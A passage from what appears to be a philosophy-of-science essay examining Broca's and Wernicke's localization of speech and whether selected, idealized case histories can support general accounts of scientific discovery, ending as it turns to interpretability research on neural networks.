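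Lorch finds that the case made little impression at first. Gratiolet, who spoke next, did not mention it, and by June the members had gone back to discussing brain size. Young, in contrast, quotes the neurologist Henry Head as saying that Broca's reports produced "the greatest excitement" in medical Paris. The two accounts are compatible if the excitement came later, after Broca published a full report in August and a second case that autumn. Even then it was slow to reach Britain, where Lorch found no notice of the discussions in the press before 1864, although British writers were reporting Broca's other work.

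### What Broca inferred from Leborgne's brain

In *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction* (April 1861), Broca concluded only that damage to the frontal lobe had caused the loss of speech "in the present case". Later writers usually cite his much longer paper of August 1861.

Broca distinguished a general faculty of language, which connects ideas with signs of any kind, from the faculty of articulate language, which produces spoken words. His patient Leborgne understood what people said to him and could express himself by gesture, so Broca thought that Leborgne had lost only the second. Broca named the condition "aphemia". He did not claim from this case to have found the seat of language as a whole. He was also unsure whether the faculty of articulate language was a memory for the movements that produce words, such as a child gradually acquires, or a matter of muscular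 coordination. He thought the first was more probable but would not commit himself on clinical evidence alone.

The damage was extensive. Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg, and the whole brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 less than the average for a man of that age. To say anything about localization, he had to work out where the damage had begun, which he did in four steps:

1. The brain had softened slowly, so the disease probably started where it had destroyed the most tissue. That was the third frontal convolution, the lowest of three folds that run from front to back along the frontal lobe. It accounted for about half of the total loss.
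2. Leborgne's symptoms fell into two periods. For ten years he had lost only his speech, and then paralysis gradually spread through his right arm and leg.
3. The convolutions do not control movement, so the paralysis must have come from the corpus striatum, a structure deep in the hemisphere.
4. The damage therefore did not reach the corpus striatum until the second period, and during the first ten years it was still limited to the frontal lobe.

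The third step was a common mistake in 1861. Young traces it to Flourens, who had concluded that the hemispheres play no direct role in movement. Broca relied on this conclusion to interpret his evidence, even though he rejected Flourens's conclusion about the unity of the hemispheres. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig produced movements in dogs by electrically stimulating the surface of the brain. Leborgne's paralysis might therefore have begun when the disease reached a motor area on the surface, so the date of the paralysis does not show when the deeper structures were first affected.

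Broca's conclusions were cautious. He considered it "extremely probable" that the faculty of articulate language resides in the frontal lobes. He thought it might reside in the second or third frontal convolution, more likely the third, but said that one could not yet know. He also set out what further cases might show. If damage to any convolution could cause aphemia, the faculty had no particular place. If the damage always affected the same convolution, scientists would have to accept localization by convolutions. If it always affected the same lobe but different convolutions, they should accept localization only by larger regions.

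According to the paper, Broca still had doubts about Bouillaud's doctrine, but he decided to conduct the autopsy "as if this doctrine were true" because that was the best way to test it. This remark is very close to how Bechtel and Richardson describe the use of a heuristic, and it supports their view of discovery better than anything in their short version of the episode.

### Lelong, Dax and the left hemisphere

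Broca's second patient, an 84-year-old man named Lelong, had suffered a stroke and could say only five words, including *oui*, *non* and a mispronunciation of his own name. After the autopsy in the autumn of 1861, Broca wrote that the damage occupied "exactly the same seat" as Leborgne's. The case persuaded him to say more about the third frontal convolution, but he kept revising his position for years.

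| Date | What Broca claimed | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| April 1861 | Frontal damage caused Leborgne's loss of speech | Confident, but about one patient |
| August 1861 | Articulate language depends on the frontal lobes, perhaps on the third convolution | The lobe extremely probable, the convolution only possible |
| Autumn 1861 | The third convolution, perhaps with the second, seems indispensable to articulate speech | More confident, from two patients |
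| 1863 | In 19 of 20 patients the damage included the third convolution, and all 20 had damage on the left | Undecided about the exact place because of a serious exception |
| 1865 | The damage that causes aphemia has a "singular predilection" for the left hemisphere | Argued at length, but open to correction |
| 1869 | People lose speech in several ways, which correspond to four elements of language | Offered as a clinical classification |

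The left-sided pattern was hard to attribute to chance. If damage on either side were equally likely to abolish speech, and each patient had damage on only one side, all 20 would have it on the left about once in a million times. Doctors chose which cases to report, but at first they were looking for frontal damage and had no reason to prefer the left.

Marc Dax, a physician in the south of France, may have noticed the link between loss of speech and the left hemisphere before Broca did. He described it in a paper dated 1836, which remained unknown until his son Gustave claimed priority for him. Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics (2013) quotes Broca's reply that he disliked such disputes, but that Dax's paper had appeared "two years after my first publications". That would be 1863, while Young dates the son's claim to 1864. Broca's reply does not quite answer the claim, since his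 first publications were about the frontal lobes and did not argue for the left side. The dates are also close enough that the Dax claim could have drawn Broca's attention to the link.

Anne Harrington's *Medicine, Mind, and the Double Brain* (1987) helps explain why the discovery that speech depends on the left hemisphere was so awkward. Physiologists had long believed that the organs of conscious life are symmetrical, and the two hemispheres look almost alike, so they expected both to have the same functions. Broca answered that the hemispheres start with the same abilities, but that the left develops earlier, so most children learn to speak with it. Harrington then traces the idea through theories of civilization, race, sex and madness, in which scientists treated the left hemisphere as the more human and rational of the two. *Discovering Complexity* cites this book, so Bechtel and Richardson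 had a much longer history available to them.

The discovery also does not fit a scheme in which decomposition comes before localization. Nobody had divided speech into a left-sided and a right-sided operation. The pattern appeared in cases that doctors had collected for another purpose, and Broca had to explain it afterwards.

### What did the critics object to?

Some critics produced counterexamples. In his review of the controversy, Bateman describes the "test case" that the surgeon Alfred Velpeau offered in answer to Bouillaud's challenge, an exceptionally talkative barber whose frontal lobes, Velpeau found after his death, had both been replaced by a tumour. In 1863 Jules Parrot reported a patient who kept his speech although the third frontal convolution had completely wasted away. Such a case counts against localization in the third convolution in general, but once Broca had specified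 the left side, it counted against him only if the damage was on that side. By 1870 there were enough cases on both sides of the controversy for Bateman and an American physician, T. W. Fisher, to write separate reviews of them, and neither was convinced.

The London neurologist John Hughlings Jackson made the more basic objection that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. Gregory later made the same point with the radio's resistor. Jackson also emphasized that patients who cannot form a sentence may still swear, as Leborgne did, and he thought the right hemisphere might produce such automatic utterances. Jackson and Broca both discussed the subject at a meeting in Norwich in 1868, as Lorch recounts in *The merest logomachy* (2008).

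Broca was less exposed to this objection than many of his followers, because he had never said all of language was in one convolution. But he did argue that a faculty that can be lost alone must be separate, and Jackson's point applies to that inference. A person might lose speech alone because the damage interrupts something that speech depends on more than other activities do. Jackson also objected to treating speech as an intellectual faculty different in kind from sensation and movement. Ferrier agreed, and he accepted Broca's location but thought the damage destroyed the motor channels for words, not a memory of them.

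In 1906 the Paris neurologist Pierre Marie disputed the location as well. He stated in the title of a paper that the third left frontal convolution plays no special role in language. Marie had examined Leborgne's brain, which Broca had kept whole for a museum, and complained that Broca had never cut it open. He considered Broca's conclusion about where the disease began highly speculative. Marie believed there was only one true aphasia (the term that had replaced "aphemia"), caused by damage further back, in the region Wernicke had described. He thought patients like Leborgne also had a disorder of articulation, caused by damage deep in the hemisphere.

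### What the scans found

Broca had not cut the brains, so later researchers could look inside them. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues published magnetic resonance images of both brains in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007). They wanted to know how deep the damage went and whether it matched what neurologists now call Broca's area, roughly the rear third of the third frontal convolution.

The damage to Leborgne's brain went much deeper than Broca could see. It had destroyed the insula, a region of cortex hidden in the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes, along with parts of the basal ganglia, which include the corpus striatum. In places the left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right, which was intact. The worst frontal damage was in the middle third of the third convolution, in front of what is now called Broca's area, though the rear third was abnormal too.

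Lelong's damage was smaller. His whole brain had shrunk, which fits Broca's report that Lelong had been in hospital with dementia for eight years before the stroke. The stroke destroyed the back part of what is now called Broca's area but did not damage the front part or the insula, which had shrunk with the rest of the brain. The two patients therefore did not have damage in "exactly the same seat", although in both it fell within the broad region that Broca named.

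Dronkers and colleagues also found damage in Leborgne's and Lelong's brains that Broca could not have seen. Both had injuries to the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a long bundle of nerve fibres that connects the front and back of the hemisphere. In Leborgne the bundle was gone along its entire length. Other studies have found that people with damage limited to Broca's area usually recover their speech within weeks, so the injury to these fibres may explain why the two men did not.

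The scans support Marie's complaint that Broca could not know how far the damage extended, but not Marie's claim that the third convolution has no special role. Dronkers and colleagues think this convolution helps to control articulation. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) concludes that imaging has "partly vindicated" Broca, which seems fair if it refers to his cautious position of August 1861. The scans alone cannot settle the matter, because there are only two brains, both have damage in several places, and an image of Leborgne's brain at his death does not show what it was like when he stopped speaking 21 years earlier.

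### Why did Broca succeed where Bouillaud had failed?

If the idea was old and the first case was poor, it is not obvious why scientists began to take localization seriously after 1861. Young calls Broca's main contribution "a propaganda victory rather than an original discovery", but admits he cannot explain the victory, since Bouillaud was at least as eminent. Young's judgment is a little ungenerous to Broca, who insisted that doctors name the damaged convolutions instead of measuring in centimetres from the front of the brain. Without that change, nobody could have compared cases closely enough to test Broca's claim.

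In his 1979 biography, Francis Schiller answers the question mostly by describing Broca himself, whom he presents as an ambitious and prolific surgeon, anatomist and anthropologist who knew how to work in the learned societies. Lorch draws on Schiller to point out that aphasia took up a tiny fraction of Broca's roughly 500 publications, and that in the 1860s people celebrated him more for his work on Cro-Magnon remains.

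L. S. Jacyna's *Lost Words* (2000) focuses more on how doctors wrote about aphasia than on Broca's talents. Jacyna asks how they turned a person who could not speak into a case that supported a theory. He also considers politics, and University at Buffalo's *Paul Broca 1824-1880* cites him on the repressive atmosphere of the Second Empire, in which Broca's society gave its members a place to discuss radical ideas. Localization was one of these ideas, because it seemed to make the mind part of the body. Gratiolet ended his reply to Auburtin by affirming his belief in the soul, and Head reported that older conservatives tended to oppose localization while younger liberals and republicans supported it.

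The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, in *Regions of the Mind* (1989), studied British researchers from about 1870 and explained their success by how they divided the work. Clinicians, surgeons and physiologists each had uncertain evidence, but could make up for it by pointing to another group's results. Ferrier, for example, warned that one could use clinical cases to support almost any doctrine, however absurd. Yet he also wrote that Broca's cases, together with his own experiments on monkeys, seemed to establish the localization of speech.

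Schiller and Star disagree most clearly, since Schiller credits an exceptional individual and Star credits a network in which no individual was essential. Star's explanation is better for the decades after 1870, when Broca had largely moved on. It works less well for Paris in 1861, before the later experiments had been done. Jacyna's emphasis on politics and Young's on timing explain more about that period. Neither shows why a committed opponent like Gratiolet should have changed his mind, and he did not change it in the proceedings that Lorch examined.

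As with phrenology in Edinburgh, these social explanations bear on why others accepted localization and leave a philosopher's account of Broca's own reasoning intact.

### From one centre to several

Wernicke was 26 when he published his book on aphasia in 1874. He described patients who, unlike Leborgne, could speak fluently but used the wrong words and had trouble understanding others. He connected their condition with damage to the temporal lobe, below and behind Broca's region, and explained both disorders with a diagram. In the notation that the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics reproduces, it has four points:

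*a* → *a*₁ → *b* → *b*₁.

In Wernicke's model, the acoustic nerve carries sound from the brainstem (*a*) to the temporal lobe (*a*₁), where the brain stores the sounds of words. Fibres connect this area to Broca's region (*b*), which stores the movements of speech, and motor nerves run from there back to the brainstem (*b*₁). A patient with damage at *b* understands speech but cannot speak, while one with damage at *a*₁ speaks but does not understand, and makes errors because the sounds of words no longer guide the choice of movements. Wernicke also inferred that someone with damage only to the connection between *a*₁ and *b* should understand well and speak fluently, but choose the wrong words.

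This is a complex localization, and it gives a reason to expect the third prediction's disorder, which occurs in a person whose centres are all intact. A list of centres would not. But the diagram does not fit Broca's own patients perfectly. Dronkers and colleagues found that both had lost fibres of the kind that Wernicke thought connected the two areas, and both were almost speechless. Their frontal damage could explain this, but it also means that their cases cannot test what happens when only the connection fails.

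Wernicke added a centre to Broca's, and he took much of his framework from his teacher, the Viennese anatomist Theodor Meynert, who had traced the fibres that run to and from the cortex. Katja Guenther's *Localization and Its Discontents* (2015) treats this influence as central. According to BSLS's *Guenther, Katja, Localization and its Discontents* (2016), psychiatrists of the period placed mental faculties in particular centres but also modelled the brain as a system of connections, based mainly on the reflex. A reflex runs from a sense organ through the nervous system to a muscle. Wernicke's diagram has the same form, and in a passage that HCPLive's *Did Wernicke really postulate only two language centers* quotes, he calls the fibres between the two areas "psychic reflex arcs".

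Guenther argues that this emphasis on connections eventually helped some researchers break with localization altogether, including Sigmund Freud, who criticized Wernicke's diagram in 1891. Star, by contrast, describes localization as becoming steadily harder to challenge. Both may be right, since Star studied London and Guenther studied the German-speaking universities. Gage and Hickok (2005), in *Multiregional cell assemblies, temporal binding and the representation of conceptual knowledge*, add that Wernicke never put everything in centres. He thought that a person's knowledge of a concept was spread across the cortex.

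The broad claim in Bechtel's version still holds. By the later 1870s neurologists had a well-known model in which several connected areas contribute to language, which they had lacked in 1861. Most researchers today would go further. Tremblay and Dick (2016), in *Broca and Wernicke are dead, or moving past the classic model*, argue that even the later version of Wernicke's model, with two areas and one pathway, is obsolete, partly because language depends on many more connections and partly because researchers cannot agree where Broca's and Wernicke's areas are.

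The account needs to correct the date and also cover the thirteen years between Broca's and Wernicke's publications. In that time, Broca turned to the left hemisphere, critics collected counterexamples, Fritsch and Hitzig found motor areas on the surface of the brain, and Meynert worked out the anatomy that Wernicke used. As with Krebs, leaving out these years suggests the wrong explanation. It implies that Wernicke was simply responding to a defect in Broca's hypothesis, when he was at least as much applying a new theory of the brain to patients with a different disorder.

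The philosophers' account is weakest in suggesting that this episode began with a direct localization of language. Bouillaud had separated the memory for words from the control of speech movements in 1825. Auburtin distinguished the organs that pronounce words from the parts of the brain that coordinate them. Broca assigned one operation, articulation, to a part of the brain and did not localize the general faculty of language. By 1869, according to *A key text in the history of acquired language disorders*, he had divided language into four elements and described several forms of speech loss, five years before Wernicke's book. Zawidzki and Bechtel are careful to write "articulate language", but their use of the example depends on ignoring the word "articulate". If Broca localized only articulation, then Wernicke found a place for another operation that Broca had already set apart, and did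 not show that Broca's region was one of several contributors to the activity Broca had assigned to it.

Not everyone moved from one centre to several. Thirty-two years after Wernicke's diagram, Marie proposed that there was only one kind of aphasia. He knew the more complex theory well and had concluded that the evidence for it was bad.

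## Can selected and idealized cases support a general account of discovery?

Even if Bechtel and Richardson corrected every date in their case histories and added every omitted colleague, they would still have only a handful of episodes, all of which they chose themselves. They want their account of discovery to apply far beyond those episodes.

In 1990 the philosophers Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour mocked the use of historical cases as a "retreat to history". Bechtel and Richardson anticipated the problem of selection, conceding in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* that an author can pick cases simply because they support a favoured theme. They call this "proof-texting", a term for defending a doctrine by quoting whichever Bible verses agree with it. They reply that their heuristics are plausible on independent grounds, that a psychological account provides a baseline against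 which other influences stand out, and that their model is only an idealization.

### Independent support and continental drift

Bechtel and Richardson's example of how to avoid proof-texting is Miriam Solomon's 1992 study of continental drift, the theory that the continents move. Solomon wanted to explain why some scientists accepted the theory more readily than others. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found in experiments that people give too much weight to salient evidence (evidence that is vivid or comes from their own experience). For example, a friend's stories about an unreliable car can outweigh published repair statistics. Solomon found that scientists who knew the rocks and wildlife of the southern hemisphere firsthand were more likely to accept drift than those who worked mainly with northern data, although everyone had access to the same data.

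The experiments had already shown that salience affects people's judgement. Solomon did not use this episode to prove it, so she could not have produced the effect by choosing a convenient case. One could still doubt that salience explains the geologists' judgements, since those who had worked in the south may have been better judges of the southern evidence and not just more impressed by it.

Bechtel and Richardson say that they too begin with an independently motivated heuristic, but admit that it lacks the "systematic and detailed experimental support" that salience has. This admission weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. Two pages earlier, they write that if their strategies were not common in human thinking, critics could dismiss their descriptions as after-the-fact accounts of particular cases. They say the strategies are real because they are "robustly represented in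 human cognition", and that claim needs the evidence they admit is missing.

Bechtel and Richardson do have evidence that people's memory and attention are limited. This means that people must use some heuristics on hard problems, but not that they use decomposition and localization. Someone with a limited memory might instead copy an explanation that worked on a similar problem. Krebs did this in 1936, before he returned to the idea of a cycle. He tried to extend a type of reaction known from the first stages of sugar breakdown to the later ones. The historical episodes must therefore help to show that scientists use these two heuristics in particular, so it matters again how Bechtel and Richardson chose them.

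Psychologists could supply some of the missing support by giving people an unfamiliar device with several interacting parts and recording whether they first attribute its whole behaviour to one part. Historians could also make a comparison like Solomon's. Bechtel and Richardson say their strategy suits ill-defined problems, in which scientists don't know what would count as a solution. If so, direct localizations should be more common in young fields than in established ones.

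### A baseline for other influences

Bechtel and Richardson want their psychological account to serve as "a kind of null hypothesis", which in statistics is a baseline assumption, such as that a drug has no effect. Historians can use the account to work out what to expect if scientists simply follow the heuristics. Where events turned out differently, they should look for another influence, such as a social interest or the limits of the available equipment.

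The philosopher of science Larry Laudan described an "arationality assumption", that a belief needs a sociological explanation only if it has no adequate rational one. Bechtel and Richardson sensibly reject this because social values can influence a reasonable decision, even though their influence is then harder to detect. But the same caution applies to their heuristics, since a hypothesis that looks like a product of the heuristics may have come from somewhere else. For example, Gall's belief in a designed universe could have led him to give each faculty its own organ even if he had had unlimited time and memory.

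The baseline is useful in Krebs's case. Someone who expected him to go from a linear hypothesis to a cyclic one would notice that he tested a cycle first and would look for the reason, but only if the account still includes the early tests. Compressing an episode tends to remove the departures that a null hypothesis should reveal, so this part of the defence gives Bechtel and Richardson a strong reason to want the historians' details.

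The comparison with statistics fails in one respect, because statisticians decide in advance how large a departure would lead them to reject the null hypothesis, while Bechtel and Richardson set no such limit. They can therefore attribute every departure to another influence and keep their account. They could make it testable, for example, by agreeing to abandon the claim that hypotheses progress from simple to complex if fewer than half of a fair sample of episodes followed that pattern.

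### When does an idealization become a distortion?

Bechtel and Richardson describe their model as a fragment of a theory of scientific "competence", a term linguists use for what speakers know about their language, leaving aside slips of the tongue and interruptions. The model similarly leaves out scientists' quirks and social setting. It is a fragment because scientists also use other strategies.

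One can tell a harmless idealization from a distortion by restoring the missing detail and checking whether the conclusion changes. For example, a physicist who ignores air resistance can predict fairly well when a cannonball dropped from a low tower will land, but not when a feather will.

Kuhn's *Reflections on My Critics* (1970) gives an example of an account that fails this test. Lakatos had written that the background to Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom was a riddle. Ernest Rutherford had proposed that electrons surround a small nucleus, but under accepted electromagnetic theory such an atom should collapse. In this account, a scientific revolution began with a conflict between two well-supported theories, as a follower of Popper would expect.

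Kuhn replied that Bohr had started with a much more ordinary problem. He was trying to improve C. G. Darwin's calculation of the energy that charged particles lose as they pass through matter. While doing this he found, to his surprise, that Rutherford's atom was mechanically unstable. He stabilized it with a theoretical device like one Max Planck had used, which also promised to explain the pattern in the periodic table. He did not turn to the light that atoms emit until later, when he was trying to reconcile his model with a rival one.

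Kuhn agreed that Bohr did, in some sense, solve the riddle. But Lakatos got the order wrong by treating a problem that Bohr solved as the one Bohr started from. Correcting the order changes the conclusion, because the revolution then turns out to have grown out of routine work rather than a clash between theories.

An omission later in the same story has a similar effect. Lakatos described the last years of the old quantum theory as full of "ever more sterile inconsistencies" and then went straight to wave mechanics, which he said replaced it. Kuhn pointed out that Lakatos had left out matrix mechanics, an earlier version of the new theory, and that matrix mechanics had developed from those supposedly sterile ideas. Including it would have contradicted Lakatos's description of them as sterile.

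Kuhn did not object to rational reconstruction as such, and said that his own version of the Bohr story was one too. He also thought Lakatos knew the facts better than many historians did. In *Notes on Lakatos* (1970), Kuhn calls himself a long-standing admirer of Lakatos's work but complains that what Lakatos took for history was "philosophy fabricating examples".

Whether an omission distorts a case history depends on the conclusion the case is meant to support. Lakatos portrayed Prout as knowing that chlorine's measured weight was 35.5, though Prout did not know this. Schindler considers the error minor, and he is right if Lakatos wanted to show only that chemists who did know the figure could reasonably keep Prout's hypothesis. But if Lakatos wanted to show that Prout himself held out against the evidence, Prout is no longer an example of this.

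The test is limited because one can restore only known details. Readers of a short account usually need to find a longer one to apply the test. Even then, a notebook may turn up later, as Henseleit's did, so an account that passes the test today could fail it later.

### Six failures out of fifty

Even accurate cases can mislead if an author selects an unrepresentative set. Suppose scientists in some field make 50 direct localizations, and later research upholds 30 and overturns 20. A philosopher then writes a book about 6 of the 20 failures and describes each one accurately.

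| | All 50 claims | The 6 in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 30 (60%) | 0 |
| Failed | 20 (40%) | 6 (100%) |

If the philosopher had drawn six claims at random, the chance that all six were failures would have been

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) ≈ 0.0024,

or about 1 in 410. A reader who believed that the selection was random would therefore have good reason to think that far more than 40% of such claims fail. But the philosopher was looking for failures. An author who does that will find six whether 6 of the 50 claims failed or all 50 did, so the book gives no evidence about how often direct localizations fail.

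The six cases do show that direct localizations can fail, how each one failed, and what the scientists did next. If one failed because an experimenter mistook the effect of an injury for the function of the injured part, other researchers can watch for the same mistake.

But the six failures alone cannot show what distinguishes failures from successes. Suppose that all six scientists relied on experiments in which they damaged a part, and that 28 of the 30 successful claims relied on such experiments too. Relying on them would then do little to explain the failures. Gall's evidence from skulls had the same weakness.

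The philosopher may also have selected cases by how they ended. Suppose that after 8 of the 20 failures scientists went on to a complex localization, while after the other 12 they gave up or proposed a different single part. If the philosopher takes all six cases from those 8, every case in the book will progress from a simple hypothesis to a complex one, even though only 40% of the failures and 16% of all the claims led to a complex localization.

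Bechtel and Richardson concentrated on failures because they think a failed decomposition is often more enlightening than a successful one, as it reveals influences that nobody had considered. A few well-chosen cases can illustrate this. However, they also write that direct localization "often guides the first explanatory models, even if it seldom survives". That is a claim about frequency, which a selection of failures cannot support.

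Bechtel and Richardson's own examples cast doubt on their claim that direct localizations seldom survive. They mention the assumptions that vision depends on the lobes at the back of the brain, that the nucleus controls a cell's heredity, and that a particular reaction in the cell has its own enzyme. Biologists still accept something close to each of these, with qualifications about other parts of the brain and the few genes outside the nucleus. Bechtel and Richardson could reply that a direct localization survives only if the part turns out to be solely responsible. Very few meet that standard, but it is so strict that this is hardly surprising. Anyone who wanted to count real cases, as in the invented example, would first have to decide what survival means.

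The missing successes matter even more when Bechtel and Richardson evaluate scientists rather than just describe them. Dimitrakos, in *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, distinguishes two ways to explain why someone changed a belief. The first is to show that the person had good reasons, which also justifies the change. The second is to give a psychological or social cause, which doesn't justify it. Saying that Gall's mind was limited, and that limited minds prefer simple hypotheses, gives only a psychological cause.

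Bechtel and Richardson try to move from causes to standards by identifying contexts where human strategies "succeed and where they fail". This seems the right approach, but it requires a record of both successes and failures. A historian could start one by listing every localization claim in a few journals over a fixed period, without first checking which claims later scientists accepted.

### Pitt's dilemma

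Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, argues that case studies cannot support philosophical claims at all. One can set out his reasoning in four steps:

1. A philosopher either chooses a case because it illustrates a claim or starts from the case.
2. If the philosopher chooses it because it illustrates the claim, it may not support the claim, because the philosopher may have manipulated the history to fit.
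3. If the philosopher starts from the case, it is unclear what to conclude, because nobody can reasonably generalize from one case, or even from two or three.
4. Even very good case studies therefore do no philosophical work, and are at best heuristics.

Pitt also complains that nobody has criteria for what counts as a case. He lists sixteen contexts in which a historian could place Galileo, from the Medici court to his struggle to support his family. Pitt also thinks that scientific concepts keep changing. Galileo observed Jupiter's moons through a telescope, whereas the space probe named after him observed one of them, Io, by sending back coded signals that computers turned into pictures. If the concept of observation has changed this much, Pitt doubts that we can learn what scientific observation is today from Galileo's observations.

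The term "localization" might also cover different strategies. Gall assigned talents to regions of the brain, while Buchner assigned fermentation to a dissolved substance. Bechtel and Richardson can include both because they allow a part to be scattered through a system. But they need to show that Gall and Buchner followed the same strategy, not only that one word can describe both.

In the second step of his argument, Pitt treats choosing a case as if it were the same as altering it. Schindler separates the two, and Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz, in *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, restate this part of the dilemma as a problem of selection bias. Their restatement is an improvement because the effects of selection bias are easier to work out. As the example of the 50 claims shows, selection bias makes estimates of frequency worthless but does not invalidate a counterexample.

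Schindler is fairly optimistic that other philosophers will correct an author's bias, either as reviewers or by publishing opposing cases. This depends on the right people reading each other. Holmes had evidence that bears on short accounts of Krebs, but he did not present it as a criticism of Bechtel and Richardson.

Schindler replies to the third step that philosophers rarely claim as much as Pitt supposes. Those who study causal explanation think that it is widespread in science, not that scientists never use any other kind. Bechtel and Richardson likewise call their strategy one among many. But "widespread" is still a claim about frequency, so limiting the claim in this way only reduces the problem.

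In *Reasoning in Biological Discoveries*, Millstein raises this difficulty about the work of Lindley Darden, another philosopher who uses cases to explain how biologists discover mechanisms. Millstein praises Darden's detailed cases from genetics, molecular biology and evolutionary biology, but doubts that their lessons apply to ecology or the study of fossils. Millstein and Robert Skipper have also argued that natural selection does not fit the definition of a mechanism that Darden developed with two colleagues. Millstein thinks this is a problem only if philosophers try to fit every biological phenomenon into the same category.

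### Burian's answer

Richard Burian, Pitt's colleague at Virginia Tech, replied in the same issue of the journal. *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* argues that Pitt's dilemma should trouble only people who believe in a single scientific method. If science has no essence, philosophers should look for limited generalizations about particular fields and expect to revise them. Burian also rejects the choice in Pitt's first step, because a philosopher can approach a case with a question in mind without having decided on the answer.

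One of Burian's cases is about localization in the literal sense. In 1927 the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet began investigating where DNA and RNA occur in embryos. Most biologists then thought that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals. By 1940 Brachet was staining the two differently with the help of an enzyme that attacks RNA but not DNA. He saw that embryos lost RNA as they gained DNA, and reasonably guessed that cells make DNA from RNA. The guess was wrong, but as he improved his techniques he found strong evidence that cells need RNA to make proteins.

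Brachet had almost no theory to guide his search. Burian calls this exploratory experimentation and argues that standard philosophical accounts leave it out. Those accounts cover experiments that test a hypothesis, suggest one by induction, or show which available explanation fits best. A single good case is enough to show that this list is incomplete, so it doesn't matter that Burian took the Brachet case from his own earlier research "for convenience".

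Burian's other main case is François Jacob and Jacques Monod's work on how bacteria control the production of an enzyme. Monod believed that other molecules could not control protein production by acting directly on DNA, while Jacob thought they interacted with DNA in many ways. They combined Jacob's method for transferring DNA between bacterial strains at a known time with Monod's methods for controlling and measuring enzyme production. They found that a transferred gene began to work within seconds, and that about an hour later something new in the cell blocked it. This helped settle the disagreement in Jacob's favour.

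The experiment required bacteria with two properties that only about 1 in 400 strains of *E. coli* have. Burian concludes that nobody is likely to find general rules for resolving such disagreements. He offers only a rule of thumb, which is to look for tools that can identify the disputed thing very specifically.

Burian recommends studying cases in groups, either by following one problem over time or by comparing how different laboratories or disciplines approached it. Bechtel and Richardson's chapter on fermentation does the first. Gall and Flourens would make a good comparison because they tried to answer the same question about the hemispheres, but the book puts them in separate chapters to illustrate separate stages.

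Burian answers the charge that case studies are useless, but he concedes that no one can escape the risks of sample bias and hasty generalization. He therefore gives little help to someone who wants to say what scientists usually do.

### Histories that philosophy has already shaped

More seriously, philosophers may influence the facts in a case history as well as the choice of case. According to Dimitrakos, Kuhn argued that if a philosophical theory supplies all of a historian's criteria for selecting and interpreting data, the data can never "react back" on the theory and change it. If Lakatos told a story in which some decision was rational, followers of a rival theory could deny that it was. Kuhn therefore advised historians to set their expectations aside and learn about past science from the people they studied. He admitted that nobody can do this completely.

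Schindler thinks that historians who followed Kuhn's advice too closely would often leave out what philosophers need to know. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, goes further and argues that no one can tell a story about the past without abstract concepts. Kinzel explains in *Narrative and Evidence* that Chang thinks philosophers should stop asking how to generalize from particular cases. When the available concepts do not fit the events a historian is describing, describing those events can produce better concepts.

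Chang's proposal suits Bechtel and Richardson well. "Direct localization" is a useful concept because it names something that Gall's organs and Buchner's zymase have in common, and neither man had a word for it. Other historians can try the concept on new episodes, and it becomes more general the more often it helps them. But having the concept doesn't tell us how common direct localization is, and Kinzel points out that Chang's proposal pushes the question of evidence into the background.

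Kinzel thinks it is still worth asking whether case studies can support philosophical claims. A case study might give philosophers new information, force them to revise a belief, confirm a claim, or decide between rival theories. Kinzel argues that case studies can provide some support even though philosophical assumptions shape them, but that they cannot decide between rival theories. Kinzel finds it ironic that philosophers have spent decades showing that the relation between theory and evidence in science is complicated, yet have tended to treat the history of science as a collection of simple facts.

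Philosophers' use of Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who discovered how to prevent childbed fever, seems to support Kinzel, because three of them each found his own theory of scientific method in the episode. As Schindler recounts, Carl Hempel thought that Semmelweis deduced predictions from hypotheses and tested them. Peter Lipton thought that he inferred the best explanation. Raphael Scholl thinks that he used John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes, which involve comparing cases and seeing what varies together.

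Schindler draws a more hopeful conclusion, because each new account had to explain more of what Semmelweis did. He also gives an example in which historical evidence did settle a dispute. The philosopher Stathis Psillos defended scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. The theory that heat is a fluid called caloric is an apparent counterexample, because it was successful but false. Psillos replied that the scientists who used the theory had not relied on the existence of caloric in their explanations and predictions. Chang and Kyle Stanford looked at the history more closely and showed that these scientists had relied on it.

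Kinzel and Schindler can both be right. The evidence about caloric refuted a factual claim that Psillos needed, but it did not end the debate about realism. Similarly, a notebook can show that Krebs considered a cycle before a linear sequence, whatever the reader thinks about heuristics, but it can't settle whether psychological or social explanations of science are better in general.

A last objection is that history could easily have gone differently, and an episode that depended on luck may be a poor guide to anything else. The philosophers Agnes Bolinska and Joseph Martin reply that some cases are "canonical" for a particular purpose. A case is canonical if the features that interest the philosopher are more or less enough to explain how things turned out. Philosophers can check this by asking what would have happened if the other features had been different.

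The date of Buchner's discovery may have depended on Munich's yeast, so the episode is a poor guide to when discoveries happen. It can still support claims about how discovery proceeds, because anyone who obtained an active juice and tried to explain fermentation with a single enzyme would eventually have found that the enzyme needed a coenzyme.

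## How have interpretability researchers used the history of localization?

A neural network consists of layers of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it, using adjustable weights. Programmers choose how to arrange the layers, but training sets the weights, so nobody decides what a particular neuron will do. Researchers who want to know how a trained network recognizes a dog must find out which parts matter and what they contribute. Several writers on interpretability have turned to the history of biology for help.

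A historical case can be useful in at least five ways. Gall's theory of the brain could serve for all of them:

- *Illustrate an idea.* Gall's organs show what a direct localization is.
- *Warn against a mistake.* Gall's habit of collecting confirmations is one to avoid.
- *Supply vocabulary.* A writer can borrow the term "direct localization" from an account of Gall and never mention him.
- *Suggest an order of research.* Someone might conclude from Gall's troubles that researchers should study the brain before they settle on a list of mental faculties.
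- *Show how often localization fails.* Gall would be one entry in a count of failures and successes.

A past case is a *template* when someone uses it to say what a present inquiry should do or expect, and not only to illustrate a term.

### Microscopes and Schwann's mistake

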